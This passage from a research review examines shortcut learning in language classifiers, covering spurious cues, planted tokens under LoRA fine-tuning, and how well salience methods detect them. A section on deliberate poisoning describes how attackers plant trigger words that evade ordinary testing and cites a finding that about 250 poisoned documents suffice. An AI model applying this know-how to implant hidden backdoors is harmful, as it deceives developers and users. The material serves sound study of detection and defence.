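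| Emotions, category | 91.5% | 33.7% | 43 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Emotions, register | 89.1% | 30.2% | 49 | 36 | 36 | 31 |
| Emotions, author | 73.7% | 18.7% | 45 | 31 | 34 | 37 |
| Beer, topic | 78.8% | 66.4% | 13 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Beer, opinion | 91.2% | 69.5% | 21 | 3 | 9 | 23 |

BERT relied on all seven types of cue. The largest drop in accuracy, from 91.4% to 20.3%, came from the word "honestly" in Go Emotions. The word never appeared in neutral training texts but appeared in every neutral text in the anti-correlated test, so a classifier that had learned to rule out "neutral" whenever it saw the word would get all of those texts wrong. Macro F1 fell less, from 0.834 to 0.353, probably because neutral texts are numerous and so count for more in accuracy than in macro F1.

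In the category tests, BERT applied the cue to names that were not in the training texts. The training texts named 150 countries and 60 cities, while the test texts named 46 other countries and 40 other cities. BERT must have recognised the new names as countries or cities, which it presumably learned to do in pretraining. Checking individual training words for correlations with the label would therefore miss part of this shortcut.

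The style results are harder to interpret because a language model, Llama-2-70B, rewrote the texts in the required styles. Zhou, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting may have changed the correct label of some middling reviews. It also made the task harder: when texts were rewritten in authors' styles, BERT was only 74% accurate on the ordinary emotions test, compared with about 91% for the word cues. Some of the drop on the anti-correlated test may therefore come from damaged texts rather than reliance on style.

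Weaker cues generally had less effect. When the researchers lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.8 on Yelp, the average contribution of "honestly" to BERT's score for five stars, measured with SHAP (a method based on Shapley values), fell from 1.58 to 0.53. One likely reason is that at 0.8, a fifth of the five-star reviews lack the word, so its absence no longer rules out five stars.

### Why size does not ensure robustness

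The Llama models usually lost less macro F1 than BERT. Averaged over the twelve tests, macro F1 fell by 33 points for BERT, 11 for Llama-2-7B, 16 for Llama-2-13B and 15 for Llama-3-8B. On average, neither the larger Llama-2-13B nor the newer Llama-3-8B was more robust than Llama-2-7B. All three Llama models relied heavily on style in Go Emotions, where their scores fell by 31 to 37 points.

These averages do not show that size makes models worse. Most of Llama-2-13B's disadvantage comes from its 56-point drop with "honestly" in Yelp. That drop was not statistically significant, which suggests that repeated runs gave very different results. Without that result, the model's average drop is 13 points.

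Another weakness of the comparison with BERT is that some Llama models did poorly even on the ordinary test, where the cue helped. For the category cue in Yelp, Llama-2-7B had a macro F1 of 0.459 and Llama-2-13B 0.431, compared with 0.652 for BERT. A model that learned little from its training data also had less chance to learn the cue. Llama-3-8B gives stronger evidence of robustness, since it scored 0.689 on the same ordinary test and lost only 2 points when the cue was reversed.

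Zhou, Tang and colleagues suggest that better pretraining may make a model more sensitive to subtle features, including misleading ones. In the beer reviews, using the opinion about aroma requires understanding a passage on another subject. Llama-3-8B lost 23 points on this test and Llama-2-7B only 3, which fits the explanation. However, BERT, the weakest of the four models by most measures, lost 21 points, so sensitivity to subtle features cannot be the whole explanation.

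### A single token under low-rank fine-tuning

Many developers fine-tune large models with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the low-compute method that Mateos Salles and colleagues studied in a paper listed on the ICLR 2026 conference site. LoRA keeps a model's original weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ is a $d \times d$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d$, where $r$ is the rank. With $d = 1{,}000$, full fine-tuning adjusts all million entries of $W$, whereas LoRA adjusts 2,000 numbers at rank 1 and 128,000 at rank 64. A higher rank also lets training change the model's internal representations in more independent directions.

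In the most extreme experiment, the researchers inserted one date at a random position in every IMDB training review of one class and none of the other. They used rank 64, then inserted the date into all 25,000 test reviews and counted the predictions.

| Training data | Predicted class 0 | Predicted class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No planted token | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Date planted in class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
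| Date planted in class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

Given the planted date, the models predicted the class it had accompanied in training in about 98% of cases or more. Half of the test reviews belong to each class, so these models were right only about half the time. One token can therefore outweigh all the prose in a review, but this result is weak evidence about rare cues because the date had revealed the label of every training review.

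### How rank changes the effect

To compare ranks, Mateos Salles and colleagues planted tokens in only half the reviews in one class. In the light version, each affected review got one token, while in the heavy version a review of average length got about 23. They measured the effect as the gap between accuracy on a test set with the same planting pattern and accuracy on clean texts. The planted tokens in this test set point to the correct label, unlike those in an anti-correlated test.

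In the light version, a higher rank widened the gap. For Snowflake's 22-million-parameter model, raising the rank barely changed accuracy on clean reviews but sharply increased accuracy on the planted test set. In the heavy version, a higher rank usually narrowed the gap, as these IMDB results (in percentage points) show.

| Model | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake, 22 million parameters | 20.1 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
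| OpenELM, 270 million | 18.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| OpenELM, 3 billion | 8.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The trend was less regular on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset with five labels. There, the gap for the 3-billion-parameter OpenELM model rose from 4.6 points at rank 1 to 8.8 at rank 64.

In *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, Mateos Salles (2026) proposes an explanation for the reversal, which he notes is not a formal proof. A planted token shifts the representation of every affected text in roughly the same direction, so LoRA can learn to use it even at a low rank. Judging the prose takes many directions, so it benefits more from a higher rank. With light planting, he argues, the token alone can reduce the training error, so extra capacity mostly strengthens the shortcut. With heavy planting, some error remains that the tokens cannot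 explain, and a higher rank lets the model learn more from the prose.

The explanation for heavy planting is plausible, but the one for light planting is incomplete, because both versions in the main comparison leave half of the affected class without a planted token. The token is therefore no more sufficient in one version than in the other. A simpler possibility is that a single token barely changes the representation of a long review, so a rank-1 update cannot detect it reliably. Twenty-three tokens would change the representation much more, so rank 1 would be enough to detect them and additional rank could help the model learn from the prose. This would fit both trends, although the experiments do not test it directly.

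It is also unclear how far the smaller gap in the heavy version shows robustness. Suppose the model correctly labels every review with planted tokens, and let $c$ be its accuracy on reviews of the same class without them. If half of that class has the tokens in the test, as in training, its accuracy rises from $c$ to $(1+c)/2$. Averaged over the two classes, the gap is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1+c}{2} - c\right) = \frac{1-c}{4}.$$

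The gap can therefore be at most 25 points. The Snowflake model's gap of 20.1 points at rank 1 means that it recognised only about 19% of that class without the tokens, while Llama-3's gap of 1 point means that it recognised about 96%. Llama-3 has little room to improve when the tokens point to the right answer, but it might still follow them when they contradict the rest of the text. A higher rank therefore helps a model classify texts without the tokens, but this test does not show that the model stops relying on them when they are present.

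Longer training also reduces the effect considerably, though Mateos Salles and colleagues correctly conclude that it does not remove it. The gap for the Snowflake model at rank 1 fell from 20.1 points after 500 training steps to 5.3 after 30,000. They also found a gap of 12.3 points for a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, much larger than the gap for the smaller Llama-3, so size alone did not prevent the problem here either.

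The type and position of the tokens mattered less. With heavy planting at rank 1, a larger Snowflake model had a gap of about 11.6 points whether dates appeared at the beginning, at the end or at random positions. The gap was 8.3 points for country names and 9.9 for HTML tags. Leftover HTML tags are common in text collected from the web, so a similar cue could enter a dataset by accident.

Some planted cues have little effect even when they are as closely linked to the intended behaviour as cues that models do learn. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes language models trained by reinforcement learning to choose between a search tool and a programming tool. When the researchers added a search-related marker to factual questions in training, the models later made many unnecessary searches on maths problems with that marker. When they added a code-related marker to maths problems in training,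 it later had almost no effect on one set of factual questions and a small effect on another. The imbalance in the training data was the same in both cases, so a cue's frequency and its correlation with a behaviour are not enough to predict whether a model will learn it.

### Cues in the examples of a prompt

Models can also pick up cues from labelled examples in the prompt (in-context learning). In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) added a cue to the end of every example that had one particular label. The cue was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then built an anti-correlated test by adding the same cue to test texts with a different label.

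With four examples in the prompt and a word as the cue, GPT-2 Large's accuracy on one set of film reviews fell from 63.5% to 22.0%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model was mostly following the cue. Two control tests suggest that the added text did not simply confuse the models. Adding the cue only to the examples usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and adding it only to the test texts changed it by less than 4.

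Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on such shortcuts. Their results for Meta's OPT models support this for the planted word but hardly for the planted sentence. The table shows drops in accuracy averaged over two sets of film reviews, one of product reviews and one of offensive posts.

| Model | Average drop with the word | Average drop with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 8.8 points | 29.6 points |
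| OPT, 2.7 billion | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 18.9 | 32.9 |

Most of the increase for the word comes from the largest model, while the four models are nearly equal for the sentence. Comparing the two GPT-2 models is even less informative, because the smaller one scored at chance on the ordinary film-review tests. It could not lose much accuracy by relying on a cue it followed only some of the time.

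In a test with eight examples, putting the cue in one example lowered accuracy more than putting it in four. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that models are good at spotting shortcuts, but that does not explain why the cue should have less effect when more examples contain it. The model may copy the label of the example most similar to the test text. If only one example contains the cue sentence, that example stands out as the closest match.

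The cue had the most effect at the end of a text and the least at random positions. Subtler cues, such as style, also worked. When all examples with one label were in the style of Shakespeare or the Bible, accuracy on SST-2 fell noticeably on test texts whose style pointed to the wrong label.

Newer models also follow misleading cues in prompts, though the closest recent evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, not sentiment. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tested Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, two instruction-following models from 2024. The cues included examples with wrong answers and examples with a square symbol as a spurious signal. The most detailed results are for a simpler cue, a suggested answer such as "I believe the answer is B". On questions the models would otherwise get wrong, placing the suggestion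 before the answer options led them to choose the suggested option more than half the time, whether or not it was correct.

*Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) found that shortcuts can also come from instructions unrelated to the task, some of which could make models with up to 27 billion parameters favour the first answer option, for instance. Mateos Salles, however, reports that planted visual cues did not spread through in-context learning in models that process both images and text. These studies used different tasks and kinds of cue, so they cannot show how often a current model would adopt an accidental cue from the examples in a sentiment prompt.

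### Deliberate poisoning

An attacker can plant a shortcut in a model's training data to control its output. This is called data poisoning, and the hidden behaviour it produces is a backdoor. The model behaves normally until a trigger word appears in its input, and then gives the output the attacker chose. The date in the IMDB experiment would be such a trigger if an attacker had planted it, since adding it to a review was enough to change the prediction.

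Models learn backdoors and accidental shortcuts in the same way. Mateos Salles notes that both arise when a model relies on an unintended feature, though only backdoors involve malicious intent. *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens* likewise describes accidental artifacts and deliberate poisoning as two possible sources of the same planted-token problem.

Accidental and planted shortcuts usually differ in how visible they are in testing. An accidental cue such as a quoted rating also appears in the ordinary test set, where it can raise accuracy. An attacker can choose a trigger that almost never occurs in normal text. The poisoned model may then give the same answers as a clean one on the whole test set, and so have the same accuracy. To notice the difference, a developer would have to test the trigger itself, which is difficult without knowing what it is.

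*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj et al., 2023) argues that training data alone cannot separate a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature without further assumptions. In ActorCorr, for example, if 72 reviews mention Morgan Freeman and all are positive, an attacker may have written them, or the reviewers may have liked his films. The dataset could be identical word for word in both cases, so any program that examined only the texts and labels would have to give the same answer for both.

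To tell planted shortcuts from natural ones, a developer needs other information, such as who supplied the reviews, or an assumption about what backdoors look like. Khaddaj and colleagues base a detection method on the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. This assumption may fail in a dataset like IMDB, where quoted ratings are a strong feature that nobody planted. The distinction may not matter to a developer who only wants a reliable classifier, because both kinds of shortcut can cause wrong predictions.

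In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using more data for the larger ones. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor at every size, even though they made up a much smaller share of the largest models' data.

In the ActorCorr experiment, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the frequency of the names but kept the size of the training set fixed, so their results cannot show whether the model needed 0.3% of the reviews or about 72 of them. If the number matters rather than the percentage, the same 72 reviews could create a shortcut in a much larger training set, where they would be harder to find. Souly and colleagues studied models that generate text, so testing this for sentiment classifiers would require repeating the ActorCorr experiment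 with training sets of different sizes.

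## Whether word-importance scores find the planted words

A developer who already suspects a trigger word can test it by inserting it into ordinary texts. Salience methods are supposed to find tokens that nobody has thought to test. Bastings and colleagues compared four such methods. The gradient norm gave the name "eastwood" the highest score in its sentence, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it one in between.

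### What the four methods measure

Let $f$ be the logit for the predicted label and $x_i$ the embedding of token $i$. The gradient $\nabla_{x_i} f$ is a list of numbers, one for each number in the embedding, so a method has to reduce it to a single score. The gradient norm does this by taking the length of the list:

$$s_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}\right)^2}.$$

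This is the L2 norm. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values instead. With either norm, a high score means that a small change to the token's embedding could change the logit a lot. The score is never negative, so it does not show which label the token supports.

Gradient times input multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products:

$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i} f \cdot x_i.$$

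The result estimates how far the logit would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant. A positive score means the token supports the prediction, and a negative score means it counts against the prediction.

The two scores can rank the same tokens in opposite orders. The invented example below uses two-dimensional embeddings and also shows the plain mean of the gradient, which some researchers use instead of a norm.

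| Token | Gradient | Embedding | L2 norm | Mean | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zeroa | (0.8, −0.8) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.13 | 0 | 0 |
| fun | (0.1, 0.1) | (1, 1) | 0.14 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The logit is far more sensitive to "zeroa" than to "fun", but the positive and negative parts of its gradient cancel in the last two columns.

Integrated gradients deals with a different problem, called saturation. Suppose a probability depends on a single number $x$ through $\sigma(10x)$. At $x = 1$ the probability is almost 100% and the curve is nearly flat, so gradient times input is only about 0.0005. Yet at $x = 0$ the probability would be 50%, so $x$ accounts for half of it. Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline $b$ that stands for missing information, moving to the real text in $m$ equal steps and averaging the gradients along the way:

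$$s_i = (x_i - b_i)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f\!\left(b + \frac{k}{m}(x-b)\right).$$

With enough steps, the scores of all tokens add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline. In the example, this gives $x$ a score of 0.5. The user has to choose the baseline, which can be a list of zeros or the embedding of a special token, such as BERT's mask token, the unknown-word token or the padding token.

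LIME needs no gradients. It makes many copies of the text, hides a random subset of the tokens in each, and records the classifier's output for every copy. It then fits a linear model to these outputs. If $z_i$ is 1 when token $i$ is visible and 0 when it is hidden, and $p(z)$ is the classifier's output, LIME looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Big(p(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2,$$

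where $\pi(z)$ gives more influence to copies that resemble the original. The weight $w_i$ is the score of token $i$. It estimates how much the output rises, on average, when that token is visible.

The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. The gradient norm and gradient times input need one gradient calculation per text, while Bastings and colleagues ran integrated gradients with 100 or 1,000 steps and LIME with up to 3,000 altered copies of each text.

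These definitions may help explain the disagreement about "eastwood". A name that counts strongly against the prediction would get a high gradient norm and a very low signed score, and both would be correct. A developer who only wants to know whether the classifier uses actors' names should look at the size of a signed score as well as its rank. But the sign cannot explain every disagreement, because methods that all measure support for the prediction can still rank the same name differently.

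### Results on the planted tokens

Bastings and colleagues tested many versions of each method on the three datasets and three types of planted shortcut. The table gives the precision of one good version of each method. A precision of 1 means the planted tokens always had the highest scores in the text. The averages are unweighted.

| Model and method | SST-2: single / context / pair | IMDB: single / context / pair | Toxicity: single / context / pair | Average |
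|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BERT** | | | | |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.70 / 0.50 / 0.47 | 0.66 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.59 / 0.78 | 0.83 |
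| **LSTM** | | | | |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.68 / 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 / 0.72 / 0.83 | 1.00 / 0.67 / 0.79 | 1.00 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.88 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.66 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.85 / 0.66 | 0.85 |

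Integrated gradients uses logits and 1,000 steps here, and LIME replaces hidden tokens with the unknown-word token. Random scores had a precision of at most 0.10, so the scores from every method in the table contain some information about the shortcut.

On BERT, the gradient norm found nearly all the planted tokens. Its lowest precision was 0.87, on long film reviews with the token-in-context shortcut. The mean rank there was 2 after rounding, so when the gradient norm missed one of the two tokens, that token was on average no lower than about fourth place. A developer who read the top five words would usually have seen both tokens. With LIME, the developer would have had to read an average of 97 tokens per review.

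On the LSTM, the gradient norm was the weakest of the four methods. Its precision on the two-token shortcuts was about 0.5, the same as if it had always found one token and missed the other. On SST-2, covering both tokens of an ordered pair took 15 positions on average, only slightly better than the 17 for random scores. Its precision for single tokens on Toxicity was also low, but this is less serious because the planted token had a mean rank of 2 and was usually among the first few.

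A method that found an easy shortcut could still fail on a slightly harder one. In the LSTM's film reviews, gradient times input found every planted token when the shortcut was a single token, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the shortcut also required a context token. The mean rank of 212 was worse than the random baseline of 161, so at least one of the two tokens was often near the bottom of the ranking. A plausible reason is that the context token supports label 0 in some texts and label 1 in others, depending on which other token is present. A method that gives each token one signed score may then count the context token as evidence against the prediction.

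A low score can also mean that the model did not use both tokens. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an image network on data in which objects in the centre and at the edge both determined the label. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. They therefore propose setting a network's weights by hand so that they know what it uses, although this makes it less like an ordinary trained model.

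This objection probably does not explain the gradient norm's failure on ordered pairs in SST-2. Gradient times input had a precision of 0.92 on the same LSTM, so it ranked both tokens highest in at least 84% of the texts, which would be unlikely if the model ignored one of them. The context shortcut on IMDB is less clear. No version of any method scored above 0.73 on the LSTM there, and that model may have relied mainly on one of the two tokens.

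### How much small settings matter

Papers often name a method without describing its configuration. For the gradient on BERT, choosing between a norm and a mean affects the results more than choosing between most methods. Replacing the L2 norm with the mean lowered precision on single tokens in SST-2 from 0.99 to 0.41, and the mean scored between 0.34 and 0.46 on the other eight tests. The L1 and L2 norms gave nearly the same results.

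In an earlier study, Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted single tokens in SST-2, and their gradient methods ranked the planted token first in only 12% to 13% of cases. Bastings and colleagues attribute this failure to the use of the mean. The mean probably contributed, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Bastings and colleagues found about 41% of their own planted tokens with it. The two teams' models and planted data also differed.

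For integrated gradients on BERT, the choice of baseline mattered most, and no baseline was best in every case. On single tokens in SST-2, precision was 0.29 with zeros, 0.71 with the mask token and 0.79 with the padding token. In IMDB, it was 0.99 with the mask token and 0.28 with the padding token. Using 100 steps gave almost the same results as using 1,000.

Starting from the probability instead of the logit also made integrated gradients worse in many tests. On Toxicity, precision for single tokens in BERT fell from 0.70 to 0.28. For the gradient norm and gradient times input the choice should not affect the ranking, because

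$$\nabla_{x_i}\,\sigma(f) = \sigma(f)\big(1-\sigma(f)\big)\,\nabla_{x_i} f,$$

and the factor in front is the same for every token in a text. Along a path from the baseline, however, that factor changes. It is close to zero wherever the model is confident, so the scores depend mostly on the short stretch where the prediction changes. The inputs on that stretch are mixtures of the text and the baseline, and nothing in the model's training resembles them.

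LIME improved with more copies. On BERT, increasing the number from 100 to 1,000 raised precision for ordered pairs in IMDB from 0.44 to 0.70, but increasing it to 3,000 added only 0.01. 100 copies were probably too few to determine the weights, since a review of 230 tokens requires 230 of them. Precision also depended on how LIME hid tokens. For the context shortcut in SST-2, precision on BERT was 0.88 when LIME replaced hidden tokens with the unknown-word token, 0.62 when it used the mask token and 0.63 when it deleted them. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT works better with the unknown-word token because that token appears during fine-tuning, whereas the mask token appears only in earlier training.

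A developer with an ordinary dataset does not know in advance which words are shortcuts, so they cannot check which of these settings finds them best. A method's best result in a planted test is therefore an optimistic estimate of how well it will work elsewhere, unless the developer repeats the test on a similar model.

### Why the order changes between BERT and the LSTM

Bastings and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the gradient norm may work well on BERT because of the model's residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. If a layer computes $x + g(x)$, its derivative is $1 + g'(x)$, so part of the gradient passes through the layer unchanged. This could make the gradient that reaches the embeddings less noisy than in an LSTM, where the gradient passes back through the text one token at a time.

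The hypothesis also doesn't explain why gradient times input, which uses the same gradient, was the worst of the four methods on BERT. Something must go wrong when the gradient is combined with the embedding.

The published figures suggest that gradient times input gave the planted token an unusually large score, but often with the wrong sign. On SST-2, the method ranked the single planted token first in 29% of texts, yet the token's mean rank was 17, so its average rank in the other 71% must have been about 23 or 24. Random scores gave a mean rank of 11, which corresponds to texts of about 21 tokens, or slightly more after BERT splits rare words into pieces. The planted token was therefore apparently either first or close to last. The same calculation for IMDB gives an average rank of about 257 in texts of roughly 240 tokens.

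Layer normalisation could cause this. This step, which transformers use throughout, subtracts the mean from each token's list of numbers and divides the list by its standard deviation. BERT applies it to the embeddings before the first layer. Multiplying a list by any positive number $\alpha$ then makes no difference, because the division cancels it. If $x_i$ goes straight into such a step, the output is the same for every $\alpha$, and its derivative with respect to $\alpha$ is zero:

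$$\left.\frac{d}{d\alpha} f(\dots,\alpha x_i,\dots)\right|_{\alpha=1} = \nabla_{x_i} f \cdot x_i = 0.$$

The expression in the middle is gradient times input, which would give every token a score of zero, however important the token was. In practice the scores are not exactly zero, for example because of the small constant that prevents division by zero, or the position information that BERT adds to a word's embedding before normalising. These leftover scores are not guaranteed to have the right sign. The gradient norm does not have this problem because it does not multiply the gradient by the embedding.

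This argument is an inference, but it also predicts another result. When integrated gradients starts from a baseline of zeros, every point on its path is a scaled-down copy of the text. The output therefore stays the same along the path, and the gradient at a fraction $t$ of the way is $1/t$ times the final gradient for every token. Averaging these gradients multiplies every token's score by the same number, so integrated gradients should rank tokens exactly as gradient times input does. On BERT, the two methods had the same precision to two decimal places in all nine tests, with logits or probabilities and with 100 or 1,000 steps. On the LSTM, which has no such normalisation, their precision differed, for instance by 0.67 to 0.35 on the context shortcut in IMDB. A baseline made of mask tokens does not produce scaled-down copies of the text, which fits its better results on BERT.

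*XAI for Transformers* (2022) starts from a more general requirement, conservation, which means that the scores of all tokens should add up to the model's output. It rewrites gradient times input as a rule for passing the output back through the network, to find the components where the total is not preserved. Scores that are all close to zero would fail this requirement whenever the logit is large.

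None of this proves that normalisation is the main cause. Ranking BERT's tokens by the absolute value of gradient times input would test this directly. If the planted tokens then rose to the top, the main problem would be that their scores had the wrong sign.

### Attention weights and selected words in beer reviews

Zhou and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation on their beer reviews with random labels, where the articles "a" and "the" were the only clue to the label. One was attention, the weights their LSTM classifier uses to average its representations of the words. Many researchers have read these weights as a measure of each word's importance.

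The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Over 11 training runs, their average share of the attention was 10.3%. The models could be accurate only by using the articles, so the articles should have received nearly all the attention.

The results were no more reliable when only half of each review had informative articles. With the informative articles in the first half, they received 15.9% of the attention on average, but the standard deviation between runs was 25.7 points. In one run the attention fell almost entirely on the right words, but this did not happen consistently when Zhou and colleagues retrained the model, so training only one model could have been misleading. With the informative articles in the second half, they received 12.0%, leaving about 12.6% for the uninformative ones.

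A likely reason is that the weights apply to the LSTM's representations, not to the words themselves. Each word's representation already contains information about its neighbours before the model averages them, so the effect of "the" can reach the average through the position of the next noun. This explanation is also an inference, but it would apply to any network that mixes information between positions before the attention step.

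The other kind of explanation was a rationale model, in which a selector picks some of the words and a classifier sees only those. The unselected words cannot influence the classifier directly, so the selection is guaranteed to be part of how it reaches its answer. However, a rationale model is a separate model and cannot explain a classifier that a developer already has.

Zhou and colleagues trained two versions, one by reinforcement learning and one with a continuous approximation of the selection step, and had them select between 7% and 15% of the words. Nearly all the models picked the articles about as well as possible. One exception tended to select the first few words of a review, though it still included some articles.

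When half of the articles were uninformative, the selections still consisted almost entirely of articles, but the version trained by reinforcement learning missed some informative articles and selected uninformative ones. Its predictions remained more than 97% accurate because one informative article is enough to predict the label. A person reading the selection would conclude that articles throughout the review mattered, when half of them were unrelated to the label. Rationales were much better than attention at identifying the type of cue, but less reliable at locating it in the review.

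### Other evaluations rank the methods differently

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020), Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues compared salience methods without planting any words. They used three datasets in which people had marked the words that justify the label: film reviews, tweets labelled by sentiment, and sentence pairs for natural language inference. They trained BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network (which looks for short patterns of neighbouring words), each from five random starting points.

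The researchers measured five properties of word-importance scores. The first was agreement with the words that people had marked. The second was faithfulness, which they tested by hiding 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the tokens, starting with the highest-scored, and recording how quickly performance fell. The third was how well the scores predicted the model's confidence. The last two were whether similar internal processing led to similar explanations across models and across texts. They scaled each measure to between 0 and 1 and averaged them.

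Averaging the products in gradient times input gives the same ranking as adding them up, because it only divides every score by the same number. The two studies can therefore be compared on three methods. In this table, the figures for planted tokens are averages over nine tests, and the combined scores are averages over three datasets.

| Method | BERT, planted tokens | BERT, combined score | LSTM, planted tokens | LSTM, combined score |
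|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| LIME | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.45 |

The studies agree completely about BERT, but they rank the methods in opposite or nearly opposite orders for the LSTM. Someone who used the combined score to choose a method for an LSTM would pick the gradient norm and miss one of the two planted tokens in most texts.

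The combined score includes properties that a developer looking for shortcuts may not want. One is agreement with people, since a method that correctly highlights a shortcut scores lower on it. Atanasova and colleagues also found that high agreement did not reliably go together with high faithfulness.

The score also doesn't clearly distinguish some methods from chance. For BERT on film reviews, random importance scores got 0.52, which was higher than the results for four of the nine methods. The test set had only 199 reviews, averaging 835 tokens each.

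Atanasova and colleagues used natural texts and several training runs, while Bastings and colleagues used made-up tokens and one run of each model. In a natural review, evidence for the label is spread over many words, and a method that ranks them all well may not be the best at finding one decisive token. The planted test is more relevant for finding a shortcut of one or two tokens because the answer is known. It is a weaker measure of how well a method explains an ordinary prediction.

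The earlier study also gives evidence of the sign problem described above. For gradient times input, Atanasova and colleagues also tried taking the L2 norm of the products instead of their mean. For BERT, this raised the combined score from 0.36 to 0.80 on sentence pairs, from 0.43 to 0.68 on film reviews and from 0.31 to 0.75 on tweets. Cancellation between positive and negative products, which normalisation would produce, explains the increase better than their suggestion that averaging so many values smooths out differences. The number of values is the same for every token, so it cannot be the reason by itself.

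In the earlier study, the mean of the plain gradient did almost as well as its L2 norm, with 0.77 and 0.78 for BERT on sentence pairs, which also seems to contradict Bastings and colleagues. But if the software made the gradients positive before averaging them, the mean would be the L1 norm divided by a constant. The results would then not conflict, because the two papers could be using the same name for different calculations.

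### Tests on decoder language models

The classifiers in these comparisons are BERT models, LSTMs and convolutional networks. Evidence for decoder language models is more recent and less direct. Eshuijs and colleagues used the actors' names they had planted in GPT-2's training data. They took 1,000 positive reviews and inserted either the name planted in negative reviews or a random name in the same place. They checked how well each method's scores separated planted names from random ones, ignoring whether the scores were positive or negative.

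LIME and the researchers' own method both separated them better than integrated gradients at every frequency tested. Their method uses the model's attention heads and needs only one pass through the model, while LIME needs 3,000. This test is easier than the one for BERT in that the researchers already know where to look and the name does not have to outrank every other word. It is also harder, because a real name has associations from pretraining and the surrounding prose still matters. They did not test the gradient norm, which worked on BERT, so it is unknown whether it works on this model.

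In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), Xie and Al-Moubayed applied salience methods to GPT-2's internal features instead of its input words. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal representation into 32,768 separate features. They then compared pairs of SST-2 texts with a small, deliberate difference, so that the correct answer was known. The scores identified the effect of an inserted sentiment signal with an AUC of 0.79. For a deleted signal, which word scores cannot highlight, the AUC was 0.52, close to chance.

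For larger models, researchers have mostly relied on tests that remove words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that these tests can mislead. One such test keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, then measures how closely the model's output matches the original. A method that gives every token a high score does better just because the test then keeps more of the text.

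On IMDB reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random scores kept 80 words on average, while four common gradient methods kept 18 to 21. Random scores got 0.132 on the test and the gradient methods got at most 0.089, which, taken at face value, would mean that random scores explain the model better than integrated gradients.

To correct this, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $n$ tokens:

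$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and combine the results. After this correction, random scores had the lowest average for keeping important words of any method, on both Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

The opposite test, which removes the highest-scored words and measures how much the output changes, remained hard to interpret. On SST-2, random scores beat every method on one of the two models. On the other, only Huang and Chan's own method beat random scores, by 0.315 to 0.312. Most methods beat random scores only when more than about half of the text was kept or removed. Huang and Chan cannot tell whether the models need a lot of context to do the task or whether the methods rank the most important words incorrectly.

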